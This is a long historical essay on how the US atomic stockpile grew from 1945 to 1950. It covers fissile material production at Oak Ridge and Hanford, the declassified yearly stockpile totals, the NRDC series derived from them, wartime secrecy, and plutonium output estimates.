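# Growth of the US atomic stockpile, 1945 to 1950

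## The first atomic bombs and how they were made

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to 299 in 1950, according to the yearly totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The stockpile includes all bombs that the government counted as held for military use, assembled or not.

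The low figure for 1947 is surprising because the country had already built the factories. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bombs, cost about $2.2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). By mid-August 1945 it had produced three nuclear explosions, one of them a test, and most of the material for a fourth. Output was low because of what a bomb is made of and the number of steps between a uranium mine and a loaded aircraft.

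### Fissile material and why it was scarce

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron, a particle without electric charge, strikes the right kind of nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, producing a chain reaction. The material whose chain reaction powers the bomb is called fissile material, and in practice it is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A small lump of it loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep the reaction going. The minimum amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass.

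Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. The two behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them, and engineers must rely on a weight difference of about one percent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Researchers at Berkeley discovered it in 1940, and chemists first isolated a weighable sample in August 1942, less than three years before the project needed kilograms of it. Gosling estimates that going from the laboratory experiment to a working separation plant meant scaling up about a billionfold.

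The Army pursued uranium and plutonium together because nobody knew which would be ready first.

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project built three plants that used different methods to separate this lighter isotope from the heavier uranium. The Y-12 plant sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which deflected the lighter ones more. K-25 pumped uranium in gas form against a porous barrier, through which the lighter molecules passed slightly more easily. S-50 used tall heated columns, in which the lighter isotope gathered near the heat source. In 1945 the three plants enriched uranium in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to at most 0.9 percent, K-25 raised it to as much as 23 percent as more of the plant came into use, and Y-12 raised it to as much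 as 90 percent.

This relay was improvised. The planners had expected K-25 to supply most of the uranium-235, but its contractors could not make a good enough barrier, and in the summer of 1943 the project cut it back to a feeder for Y-12. Y-12's magnets needed a lot of copper, which was in short supply, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind them instead. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil then shorted the coils, and in December 1943 Major General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command of the project, shut the first production unit down. By the end of February 1944 the second unit had made about 200 grams of uranium at 12 percent enrichment, far below what a bomb required. The Army added S-50 late, as a supplement and a backup. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, the three plants together yielded enough enriched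 uranium for one bomb during the war.

To make plutonium, the chemical company DuPont built three large nuclear reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Each was a block of graphite with some 2,000 tubes running through it, which together held about 200 tons of natural uranium. Inside, the uranium-235 fissioned at a controlled rate and gave off neutrons. Some atoms of uranium-238 absorbed a neutron and, over the following days, decayed into plutonium-239. The method needs no enrichment, and since plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two. But the yield is tiny. The National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium* gives a ratio of about 4,000 pounds of uranium to one pound of plutonium.

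Hanford also began badly. B Reactor, the first of the three, started up on 13 September 1944, but on 28 September its power fell until it shut down. The physicists traced the fault to xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. They waited a few days for the xenon to decay, then restarted the reactor. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* describes how they eventually overcame the effect by running the reactor at higher power.

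### Two kinds of bomb

The Hiroshima bomb, code-named Little Boy, was a gun-type bomb. An explosive charge fired one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. Each piece was too small to sustain a chain reaction, but together they were large enough. The design was simple but very wasteful. Of the bomb's roughly 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, only about 1.38 percent underwent fission, according to Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026). It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Nobody set off a complete gun-type bomb before Hiroshima, because the designers trusted the components, which they had tested separately, and had no uranium to spare. A single bomb took all the purified uranium-235 that the project had collected, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023).

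The Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, was an implosion bomb. Conventional explosives surrounded a ball of plutonium, the core, and crushed it until it was dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The core weighed about 6.2 kilograms and was roughly the size of a softball. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Little Boy and Fat Man* (2014), about one kilogram of the plutonium fissioned, with a force of about 21,000 tons of TNT. Fat Man produced a larger explosion than Little Boy with about a tenth of the fissile material, but its design was harder to make work because the explosives had to squeeze the core evenly from every side at once.

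Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, at first planned both a plutonium gun and a uranium gun, with implosion as a fallback. Its physicists then found that the first plutonium from a reactor contained plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. In a gun, those neutrons would start the reaction too early, and the plutonium would melt before the two pieces had come together. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. After that, Hanford's plutonium could be used in a bomb only if implosion worked, and Gosling writes that implosion "looked like a long shot" at the time.

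The following month, Groves told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, to expect one gun-type uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion bombs might be ready sooner, he said, if the experiments succeeded. The experiments succeeded later than he hoped. Los Alamos's first test of an implosion device, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped an implosion bomb on Nagasaki 24 days later.

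### From ore to aircraft

Most of the uranium used to make the Nagasaki bomb came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, the head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to New York to keep it out of German hands. It stayed in a Staten Island warehouse for more than two years, according to the National Park Service. Canada supplied a smaller amount, which the BBC's *The forgotten mine that built the atomic bomb* (2021) estimates at about 900 tonnes, and a mine in Colorado also supplied some. Without foreign ore, Oak Ridge and Hanford would have had little to process.

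Refineries in Canada and the United States turned the ore into metal. At Hanford, machines shaped the metal into slugs the size of a roll of coins, and workers sealed each slug in an aluminium can. Problems with the canning nearly stopped the rest of the work. Many early cans failed their vacuum tests because of faulty welds, and in the summer of 1944 the project did not have enough good slugs for the reactors.

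After irradiation in the reactor, the slugs dropped into a pool of water. They were intensely radioactive, so workers had to wait before processing them. Remote-controlled rail cars then took the slugs to the separation plants, which were concrete buildings 800 feet long. Operators there worked behind thick shielding, using periscopes and television monitors, to dissolve the slugs and extract the plutonium, which left Hanford as plutonium nitrate. Los Alamos converted the nitrate to metal and shaped it into a core. Ten months passed between the first start of B Reactor and the Trinity test, even though Groves put speed ahead of money. To make more bombs in a given year, the United States needed the reactors and separation plants running well before that year began.

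The bomb's other parts (the explosives, detonators, fuses, casing and initiator) were produced separately. The initiator, a small part made with polonium and beryllium, supplied neutrons to start the chain reaction. It lost strength within months, so the laboratory had to keep making replacements even for existing bombs. A shortage of any one part left the others unused, and this happened on a large scale after the war. According to the encyclopedia article *Fat Man*, in August 1946 the Army had electrical and mechanical parts for about 50 implosion bombs in store at an airfield in New Mexico, but only nine plutonium cores.

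The last steps were assembly and loading. B-29 bombers of the 509th Composite Group, which had trained for the atomic missions, flew the components of the Nagasaki bomb to Tinian, a Pacific island within range of Japan, where a specialist team assembled them. The finished bomb weighed 10,800 pounds and measured five feet across. The ground crew lowered it into a pit and raised it into the aircraft with a hydraulic lift. In 1945, turning a core stored in a New Mexico vault into a weapon therefore took many people several days, and an attack also required a modified B-29 with a trained crew and a base within range of the target with a loading pit.

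### Who ran the programme

Until the end of 1946 the Manhattan Engineer District, a branch of the Army's Corps of Engineers, ran the whole project under Groves. Contractors did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the Hanford reactors, the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran Y-12, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was director. Wartime secrecy gave Groves unusual freedom, since he could count on White House money and make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

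In September 1945, just after the war ended, Groves closed S-50 and put the first-stage units of Y-12 on standby, because an improved K-25 could now feed the second stage directly. Hanford kept its three reactors running but shut one of its two separation areas. Los Alamos was assigned to produce a stockpile. Groves moved the engineers who would assemble the bombs to Sandia Base in Albuquerque, about 60 miles away, so even in peacetime the people who made the cores worked in a different place from those who assembled the weapons.

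Congress spent much of the following year arguing over who should own the bomb. An early bill would have given the military a strong presence on the governing commission, and many project scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five full-time civilians. On 1 January 1947 the AEC took over the plants, the laboratories and, despite Groves's opposition, custody of the weapons. The officers who would have to plan and fly an atomic attack therefore did not hold the bombs.

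### Three dates

The United States tested the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, but there is no agreed date for its first usable arsenal, meaning a store of bombs that trained crews could assemble and deliver in the numbers a war plan called for. It had no such arsenal in mid-August 1945, when it had used both its bombs and was still preparing a third. The 13 bombs of 1947 are a doubtful candidate, because turning a stored core into a bomb loaded on a B-29 took so much work. The 299 bombs of 1950 are a much better one, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, on 29 August 1949.

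## What the declassified stockpile figures count

The totals of 13 and 299 come from one table, which the Department of Energy and the Pentagon agreed to release in the 1990s. For each year, it lists the number of bombs in the stockpile, their combined explosive force in megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and the number of bombs built and retired. Its first nine rows follow. The last column shows the average force per bomb in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), calculated by dividing the megatonnage by the number of bombs in the stockpile.

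| Year | Total | Megatons | Built | Retired | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 43 | 6 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 123 | 3 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 264 | 135 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 284 | 145 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 644 | 241 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 345 | 17 | 62 |

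Each total equals the previous year's total plus that year's builds minus its retirements, so the 1950 total is 170 + 264 − 135 = 299. Builds from 1945 through 1950 add up to 443 and retirements to 144, which also leaves 299. This consistency makes a misprint unlikely, but the underlying records could still be wrong. The U.S. Department of Energy warned that it had worked from the records available and might revise the quantities if it re-examined its method. Its *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) reprinted the same figures.

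The average yield for the first three years is exactly 20 kilotons, which suggests that someone calculated the total yield by multiplying the number of bombs by a standard value close to the Nagasaki bomb's 21 kilotons. After that the average rises because newer designs were more powerful. The 1950 stockpile had 23 times as many bombs as the 1947 stockpile but almost 37 times the total yield. In 1951 the total yield nearly quadrupled while the number of bombs grew by less than half. A count of bombs therefore understates how fast the arsenal's destructive power grew, and the gap widens after 1949.

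### Built, retired and rebuilt

The Department of Energy defined retirement as "an accounting change" in which the government took a bomb off the stockpile's books and handed it over for conversion, modification or eventual dismantling, so a retired bomb was not necessarily scrapped. The department added that the numbers "depend critically" on how one defines retirement. A bomb converted into a newer model would count once as a retirement and, presumably, again as a build.

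Retirements matter most for 1950, when the government retired 135 bombs, about four-fifths as many as it had held a year earlier. It had retired only nine in all the years before. The timing fits the arrival of the factory-made Mark 4, which went into production in March 1949 and replaced the hand-built Mark 3. Most of the 135 were probably old bombs whose cores or fissile material went into new ones.

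If so, the 443 builds through 1950 required less than 443 bombs' worth of new plutonium and uranium. At the extreme, if the material of every retired bomb went into a new one, they needed only enough for 299. Builds more than doubled, from 123 in 1949 to 264 in 1950, but the stockpile grew by 120 bombs in 1949 and 129 in 1950. The build column is a fair guide to how busy the assembly lines were, and the total is the right figure for the size of the arsenal. Neither column measures the output of fissile material.

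### What was on the shelf, and when

The total also does not show how many bombs a crew could have loaded on a given day. When the AEC reported to President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. The early totals most closely follow the number of plutonium cores, the scarcest part. The official total for 1946 is nine, and the Army had nine cores in store that August.

The government still counts warheads that lack some of the parts they need to work. The Pentagon's fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) includes these "inactive" warheads, which are kept in a depot, but leaves out retired warheads waiting for dismantling, even though many of them are physically intact. By this definition, the stockpile held 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Just after the release, the nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen put the number of assembled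 American warheads, including retired ones, at close to 9,600, nearly twice the official figure (*United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*). In the 1940s, by contrast, the stockpile figure was larger than the number of assembled bombs.

The official table lists totals by year but doesn't give the day of the year they apply to. *History of the nuclear stockpile*, an August 1985 article by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, gives dates for two of them, at least nine bombs on 30 June 1946 and 13 at the end of June 1947. The federal fiscal year then ended on 30 June, and the Pentagon's 2010 chart of the whole series also runs by fiscal year. So the 1947 figure is for the middle of that year.

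The first row must be an exception to the 30 June date, because the United States had not yet tested a bomb by then in 1945. The two bombs listed must be ones that Los Alamos completed after the war, and the count probably dates from the end of 1945. They cannot be the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the table includes them in the total of nine for 1946.

The dates also matter for two bombs that seem to be missing from the table. In July 1946 the United States exploded two implosion bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test series called Operation Crossroads, to study their effects on warships. The first exploded on 1 July, the day after the fiscal year closed. If the nine bombs counted on 30 June had included these two, the stockpile would have fallen to seven during July, and the laboratory would have had to build six more to reach 13 a year later. The table lists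 four builds for that year and no retirements. Either the Army had set the two test bombs aside before anyone counted the stockpile, or a clerk later subtracted them from the builds. The first explanation seems more likely, because the Army still had nine cores in August, after both tests.

The total number of nuclear explosives the country had made is therefore the number it held plus the number it had used. By June 1947 it had used five: the Trinity device, the two bombs dropped on Japan and the two at Bikini. Adding the 13 in the stockpile gives a total of 18. The two bombs used at Bikini were a large number for the time, equal to the whole stockpile in the first row of the table and to half of what the government added in the year after the tests.

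### The other series

Readers will often find different figures for the American stockpile from 1945 to 1950: 6, 11, 32, 110, 235 and 369. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that long tracked nuclear arsenals, gives these figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives them too. For 1947 and 1948, they are more than double the official totals.

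Each number in the second series is the average of two consecutive official totals, rounded up where necessary. This pattern suggests that the two series do not count different objects, such as complete weapons in one and cores or casings in the other. Casings are easy to rule out from the 1946 figure alone, since the second series has 11 for that year and the Army had about 50 sets of parts. Cores are harder to rule out from a single year.

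| Year | Official total | Official total, next year | Average | NRDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 50 | 31.5 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 170 | 110 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 299 | 234.5 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 438 | 368.5 | 369 |

The match holds for sixteen consecutive years, through 1960, and breaks in 1961. To average 1961 with 1962, the compilers would have needed the official total for 1962, which the government kept secret until 2010. They had to estimate, and their figure was 24,111, whereas the averaging rule would have given 23,885.

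The NRDC table, headed "End Year", gives figures for 31 December, and each is the midpoint between the official figures for the 30 June before and the 30 June after. A separate count of cores, or of anything else, would not match the midpoint every time. The NRDC series is therefore almost certainly the official one moved forward by six months, on the assumption that the stockpile grew at a steady rate through each year. It is not an independent check on the government's figures, and the two series do not disagree about how many bombs there were.

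Which series to use depends on the date in question. The official totals are actual counts and belong with the build and retirement columns. Their dates are close to the main crises of the period. The Soviet blockade of Berlin began on 24 June 1948 and the Korean War on 25 June 1950, each within a week of the end of a fiscal year, so the relevant figures are about 50 and about 299. Using 110 for the start of the blockade would overstate the stockpile by a factor of two. The Soviet test of August 1949 falls between the official figure of 170, from two months earlier, and the second series' figure of 235, from four months later.

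The second series is an interpolation, but it is useful for events near the turn of a year, such as the Chinese offensive in Korea in the last weeks of 1950. It is misleading for 1945, because the official figure of two is probably already a December figure. Gartner also lists all the early bombs under a heading for strategic warheads "deliverable by bomber", which describes the type of weapon and doesn't show that enough suitable aircraft and crews existed.

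### Who knew the number

Very few people knew any of these figures at the time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material. Information in this category stayed secret unless an authority released it. The guide that the AEC adopted in March 1948 declassified much basic chemistry and physics but kept all information on "production capacity and stocks available" secret.

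The secrecy extended to the AEC's own advisers. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes a meeting on 2 February 1947 of the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that was meant to guide the programme. Oppenheimer had asked for the size of the stockpile and the rate of production. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, agreed to supply them only by word of mouth, with military representatives in the room, and to an accuracy of "plus or minus 20 percent". The staff left and those who remained closed their notebooks. Robert Bacher, a physicist and AEC commissioner who had just come back from Los Alamos, then recited the numbers. A few weeks earlier, only Groves and a handful of his people had known them.

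Compared with the table, the 20 percent margin of error probably amounted to less than two bombs. According to Norris and colleagues, the first production model of the Mark 3 entered the stockpile in April 1947, so the total in February was probably still about nine. The committee, which now knew roughly how small the stockpile was, went on to discuss whether weapons or reactors should come first, and nearly all its members agreed to put weapons research first.

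Congress had less information. On 31 January 1949 Senator McMahon, the principal author of the 1946 Act, told the Economic Club of Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had, although he had sat on the congressional atomic energy committee from its beginning and had just become its chairman. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked, in a speech that the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* drew attention to again in 2010. The stockpile had held 50 bombs seven months earlier and would hold 170 five months later, so the answer was between fifty and five hundred. McMahon had not decided whether the public should have the figure, but he complained that secrecy of this scope was unprecedented in peacetime and that it prevented the legislators who voted the money from judging whether the programme was large or small.

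In 1972, a quarter of a century after Bacher's recital, the official historians still could not print the numbers. Hewlett and Duncan had full access to the AEC's files, but they note in their preface that their account of the debates over weapon requirements lacks the figures a reader would need to evaluate them.

### How the figures came out

In May 1982 the historian David Rosenberg brought the stockpile of 1945 to 1950 to a wider readership with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The totals for 1945 to 1948 were public well before the Department of Energy issued its full table, which added those for 1949 to 1961.

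Declassification was slow because the law required both the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense to consent. According to a chronology in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000), the Energy Department proposed releasing the numbers in 1992, and the Defense Department refused. The two then agreed to release the figures through 1961. They stopped there because some weapon types that entered service in 1962 were still in the stockpile, and a total that included them might have revealed something about current forces. In 1998, the Defense Department also refused a proposal to extend the release through 1964.

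The fact sheet containing the table is usually dated 1993, but the evidence for June 1994 is stronger. The Pentagon's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* dates the release to December 1993, and Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, also gives 1993. However, the energy department's own chronology gives 1994, and its table includes a count of warheads dismantled in 1994 "as of April", which could not have been included in a December 1993 release. A report from the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*, describes Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary releasing stockpile data up to 1961 at a press conference on 27 June 1994. She had held her first conference on openness on 7 December 1993, and later writers may have merged the two events.

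On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon released the totals for 1962 to 2009. An official at the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010) told reporters that the older figures were already public and that the new ones brought them up to date. Together, the two releases formed the first unbroken yearly series from 1945.

Later administrations have alternately published and withheld current totals. The Trump administration declined in 2019 to release the latest one, as InDaily's *US nuclear warhead tally a state secret under Trump* (2019) reported. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, stopped, and resumed again in 2024 with a figure of 3,748 warheads for September 2023. TWZ's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* notes that the 2024 release included a chart going back to 1945. These reversals did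 not affect the figures for the 1940s, which have stood since O'Leary's release.

### What outsiders guessed

While the numbers were secret, people outside the government had to estimate them, and their early estimates were far too high. In January 1947 *Atom Bomb Question* (1947), in New Zealand's Bay of Plenty Beacon, reported that Chapman Pincher, the weapons expert of London's *Daily Express*, thought the United States probably had 96 atomic bombs. Pincher started with eight bombs in stock at the time of Nagasaki, subtracted the two used at Bikini, and added six for every month since, which came to 90 over fifteen months.

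The true figure was about a tenth of Pincher's estimate. He was right to subtract the Bikini bombs, but his other two assumptions were wrong. The United States had no reserve of bombs in August 1945, and it added only 11 in fiscal years 1946 and 1947 combined, according to the official table, not six a month. Pincher also described the weapon as a 25-foot gun that fired one lump of plutonium at another, with 100 pounds of plutonium in all. Los Alamos had abandoned the plutonium gun in 1944, and the Nagasaki bomb used about a seventh as much plutonium. When asked for comment, Groves would neither confirm nor deny any of it and called it a "very interesting story". He had no reason to correct Pincher if he wanted the world to think the arsenal was large.

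Specialists with far better information also overestimated the stockpile. In 1985 Norris and colleagues wrote that scarce materials and laborious production had kept it to "only seven hundred by 1950". They knew the correct figure for 1947, which was already public, but the official total for 1950 turned out to be 299. Even the end-of-year estimate of 369 is little more than half of theirs, and the stockpile did not reach 700 until fiscal 1952. Their figure is close to the 727 bombs built through 1951, so they may have counted the bombs produced without subtracting those returned for conversion.

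The same researchers estimated the later arsenal well. They put the 1967 peak at just under 32,000 warheads, against an official 31,255, and the stockpile at the time they were writing at about 25,500, against 23,368. By February 2009, the estimate by Kristensen and his colleagues was within 87 warheads of the 5,113 that the Pentagon announced the following year. The first years were the hardest to estimate because the numbers were so small. An error of a few bombs a month hardly matters in an arsenal of 30,000, but in 1947 it was enough to produce an estimate of 96 bombs when there were nine.

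## How fast plutonium and enriched uranium were produced

Chapman Pincher's guess of six new bombs a month was far too high for 1946, but in the last weeks of the war Groves had expected about that rate. On 30 July 1945 he sent General Marshall a schedule that projected three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, with a marked increase early in 1946 (Dannen 2015, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*). At that pace the United States would have passed 13 bombs before the end of 1945, but it did not do so until the middle of 1947.

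### The third bomb and the forecast of three a month

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next implosion bomb was ahead of schedule. It was originally due to be ready for the first good weather after 24 August. Groves now expected to ship the last components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, so that a crew could drop the bomb on the first suitable day after 17 or 18 August.

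Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". According to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*, Groves also advised him to hold back the shipment to give the Japanese government time. The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* recounts that Truman told his cabinet the same day that there would be no more atomic bombing.

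Japan had still not surrendered on 13 August, and Marshall wanted to know how many bombs he could count on if it fought on. Two officers discussed this by telephone. Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* identifies them as General John E. Hull of the Army staff and Colonel L. E. Seeman of the Manhattan Project. Seeman said that one bomb was waiting for an order to ship and could be dropped on 19 August. The next would follow in early September, and after that he expected about one every ten days. This meant three definite bombs by the end of September, with a possible fourth, and probably three more in October, for a total of seven at most.

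Japan announced its surrender two days later, so the forecast was never tested in the Pacific, but it can still be checked against the reactors' output.

### How much plutonium three reactors could make

A reactor's plutonium output can be calculated from the heat it produces. Fissioning about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of energy (a million watts sustained for a day). One neutron from each fission has to keep the chain reaction going, and the graphite, cooling water and fuel cans absorb some of the others. On average, slightly less than one neutron per fission is left to turn an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium, so the yield is a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. In *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*, Milan quotes the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, who round it to one gram.

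Plutonium production can be calculated from a reactor's heat reliably enough for auditing. To help the Department of Energy confirm how much plutonium Hanford had made over its whole life, the site's contractor, Westinghouse Hanford, compared this calculation with the accounting records. Its report *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* found the two consistent, at 67.4 metric tons.

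The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* (1996) gives a design power of 250 megawatts for each of the three wartime reactors, B, D and F. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, the sum for a month is:

3 × 250 megawatts × 30 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 20 kilograms

A Nagasaki core took 6.2 kilograms, so 20 kilograms was enough for slightly more than three. Seeman's figure of three bombs a month was the full output of the three reactors.

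Hanford could supply enough plutonium for about half of the seven bombs Groves forecast for December, and the others would have had to use uranium-235. He planned for one of the September bombs to be an implosion bomb made from uranium-235, with about two-thirds of the power of the device tested in New Mexico, and he hoped to bring the uranium version up to full strength by November. Los Alamos had not tested a uranium implosion bomb, so the forecasts for November and December were more speculative than Seeman's.

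### What Hanford actually delivered

The monthly figures for the first two years come from a reconstruction by the historian Alex Wellerstein, *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025). Wellerstein used a graph from the Army's secret history of the project. The Department of Energy blanked out the graph when it released the volume in 2014, but an earlier reviewer had cleared it for release in 1991. The surviving copy is a microfilm scan with illegible labels, so Wellerstein measured the curves in pixels and inferred that one of them showed the running total of separated plutonium in kilograms.

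Two other records support that inference. A Hanford document lists plutonium shipments totaling 36.0 kilograms for January to April 1947, and the graph shows 32.9 kilograms for the same months. Los Alamos had received 27.5 kilograms by 29 August 1945, and the graph shows 32.8 kilograms at Hanford by the end of that month. The difference is about what Hanford separated in ten days, and Wellerstein thinks packing, trucking and processing took roughly that long. The monthly figures are rough, but the totals are probably accurate to within about 10 percent.

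The table groups his monthly figures into periods. The last column divides the monthly average by 6.2 kilograms.

| Period | Plutonium separated (kg) | Average per month (kg) | Nagasaki cores per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 1945 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| May to September 1945 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| October 1945 to January 1946 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 |
| February to August 1946 | 104.8 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
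| September 1946 to April 1947 | 75.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |

By calendar year, Hanford separated about 102 kilograms in 1945 and 167 in 1946.

From October 1945 to January 1946, plutonium output almost exactly matched the reactor calculation. F Reactor, the last of the three, started in February 1945, but the separation plants did not deliver 20 kilograms in a month until October because the slugs had to spend months in the reactor and then cool before workers could dissolve them.

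Seeman's ceiling of seven bombs by the end of October also looks realistic. Seven all-plutonium cores would have needed 43 kilograms, on top of the 12 that the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb had used. Hanford's running total passed 55 kilograms in the middle of October. Allowing ten days for delivery to Los Alamos, and more time to shape the core and fly it to Tinian, the seventh bomb would have been ready in early November. If Los Alamos had made even one of the seven from uranium, as Groves intended, all of them could have been ready in October.

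The Army had good reason to expect three bombs a month. Hanford produced enough plutonium for that many for a few months after the war, before its production rate fell by half.

### Swollen graphite

Fast neutrons were damaging the reactors' graphite by knocking carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal. The displaced atoms lodged between the crystal's layers and pushed them apart, so each block slowly swelled, and the tubes that held the slugs and cooling water began to bend. If a tube bent far enough, operators could not push slugs through it, and a jammed slug without enough cooling water could melt. Nobody had run a large reactor for more than a year, so the engineers did not know how long the three would last and had to consider that all of them might fail within a few years.

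In 1946 the Army shut down B Reactor and ran D and F at reduced power. Wellerstein writes that it closed B to preserve the reactor's life. Gerber (1992), in *Legend and Legacy*, a history written for Hanford's contractor, gives the more specific reason that the Army wanted to keep B as a future source of polonium-210 for initiators. The two explanations are compatible, because if D and F had worn out with no reactor in reserve, nobody could have replaced the short-lived initiators, and the existing bombs would soon have been useless.

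Wellerstein dates the shutdown of B reactor to March 1946 and Gerber dates it to December, but the production figures fit March better. Output fell from about 15 kilograms in August to under 10 in September and stayed near that level through the winter. A December closure could not have caused the September drop, and it should have caused another large drop in the spring of 1947.

Gerber instead attributes the lower power at D and F to cost. After the war the Army had no instructions from Congress or the White House about what the plants were for, and Groves, told only to carry on as he thought best, cut spending. Hanford's contractor workforce fell from 10,000 in September 1945 to 5,000 in December 1946, and DuPont handed the site over to General Electric in September 1946. Lower power saves money and also slows the swelling, so the decision could have served both purposes, and the output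 figures alone can't separate them.

An output of 9.4 kilograms of plutonium a month corresponds to about 350 megawatts of heat, which is what Hanford's D and F reactors would have produced at 70 percent of their design power with the B reactor shut down. Hanford's power had by then fallen to less than half of its wartime capacity.

Heat countered the swelling because many displaced atoms in hot graphite move back into place, which shrinks the block again. Helium, which conducts heat well, had kept the graphite in the wartime reactors fairly cool. When engineers mixed in carbon dioxide, a poorer conductor, the graphite ran hotter and the swelling slowed and partly reversed. General Electric restarted the B reactor in 1948.

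The fear of early reactor failure proved wrong. *Plutonium Acquisitions* records that B ran until February 1968, D until June 1967 and F until June 1965. After upgrades in the 1950s, B reached 2,210 megawatts, almost nine times its design power. But the engineers of 1946 could not have known this, and they had no spare reactors to experiment on.

### Ore and wasted uranium

The reactors also consumed a great deal of uranium. According to the National Park Service, each kilogram of plutonium required 4,000 kilograms of uranium, so producing 20 kilograms of plutonium a month took 80 metric tons of uranium, or nearly 1,000 a year. Enrichment needed less. To produce 1,673 kilograms of uranium-235 in fiscal 1947, Oak Ridge had to process at least 240 metric tons of natural uranium, and more in practice because its plants could not extract all of the uranium-235.

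Operators removed the slugs from the reactor early, with nearly all of their uranium unchanged. Leaving them in longer would have yielded more plutonium per ton, but some of the plutonium-239 would then have absorbed another neutron and become plutonium-240, the isotope that had made a gun-type plutonium bomb unworkable. Groves warned in his July 1945 memorandum that as Hanford's production rate rose, an "undesirable isotope" would build up and might set off the implosion bomb too early, though he still expected an explosion equal to thousands of tons of TNT.

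The separation plants then threw that uranium away. Workers dissolved the slugs in acid and added chemicals that formed solid bismuth phosphate, which carried the plutonium down with it. The uranium stayed in the liquid, which went into underground waste tanks. This uranium was still good because it retained nearly all of its uranium-235. Four metric tons of natural uranium contain about 28 kilograms of uranium-235, and making a kilogram of plutonium uses up little more than one kilogram of it. At the same ratio of 4,000 kilograms of uranium to one of plutonium, Hanford had put roughly 1,100 metric tons of uranium into its tanks by the end of 1946.

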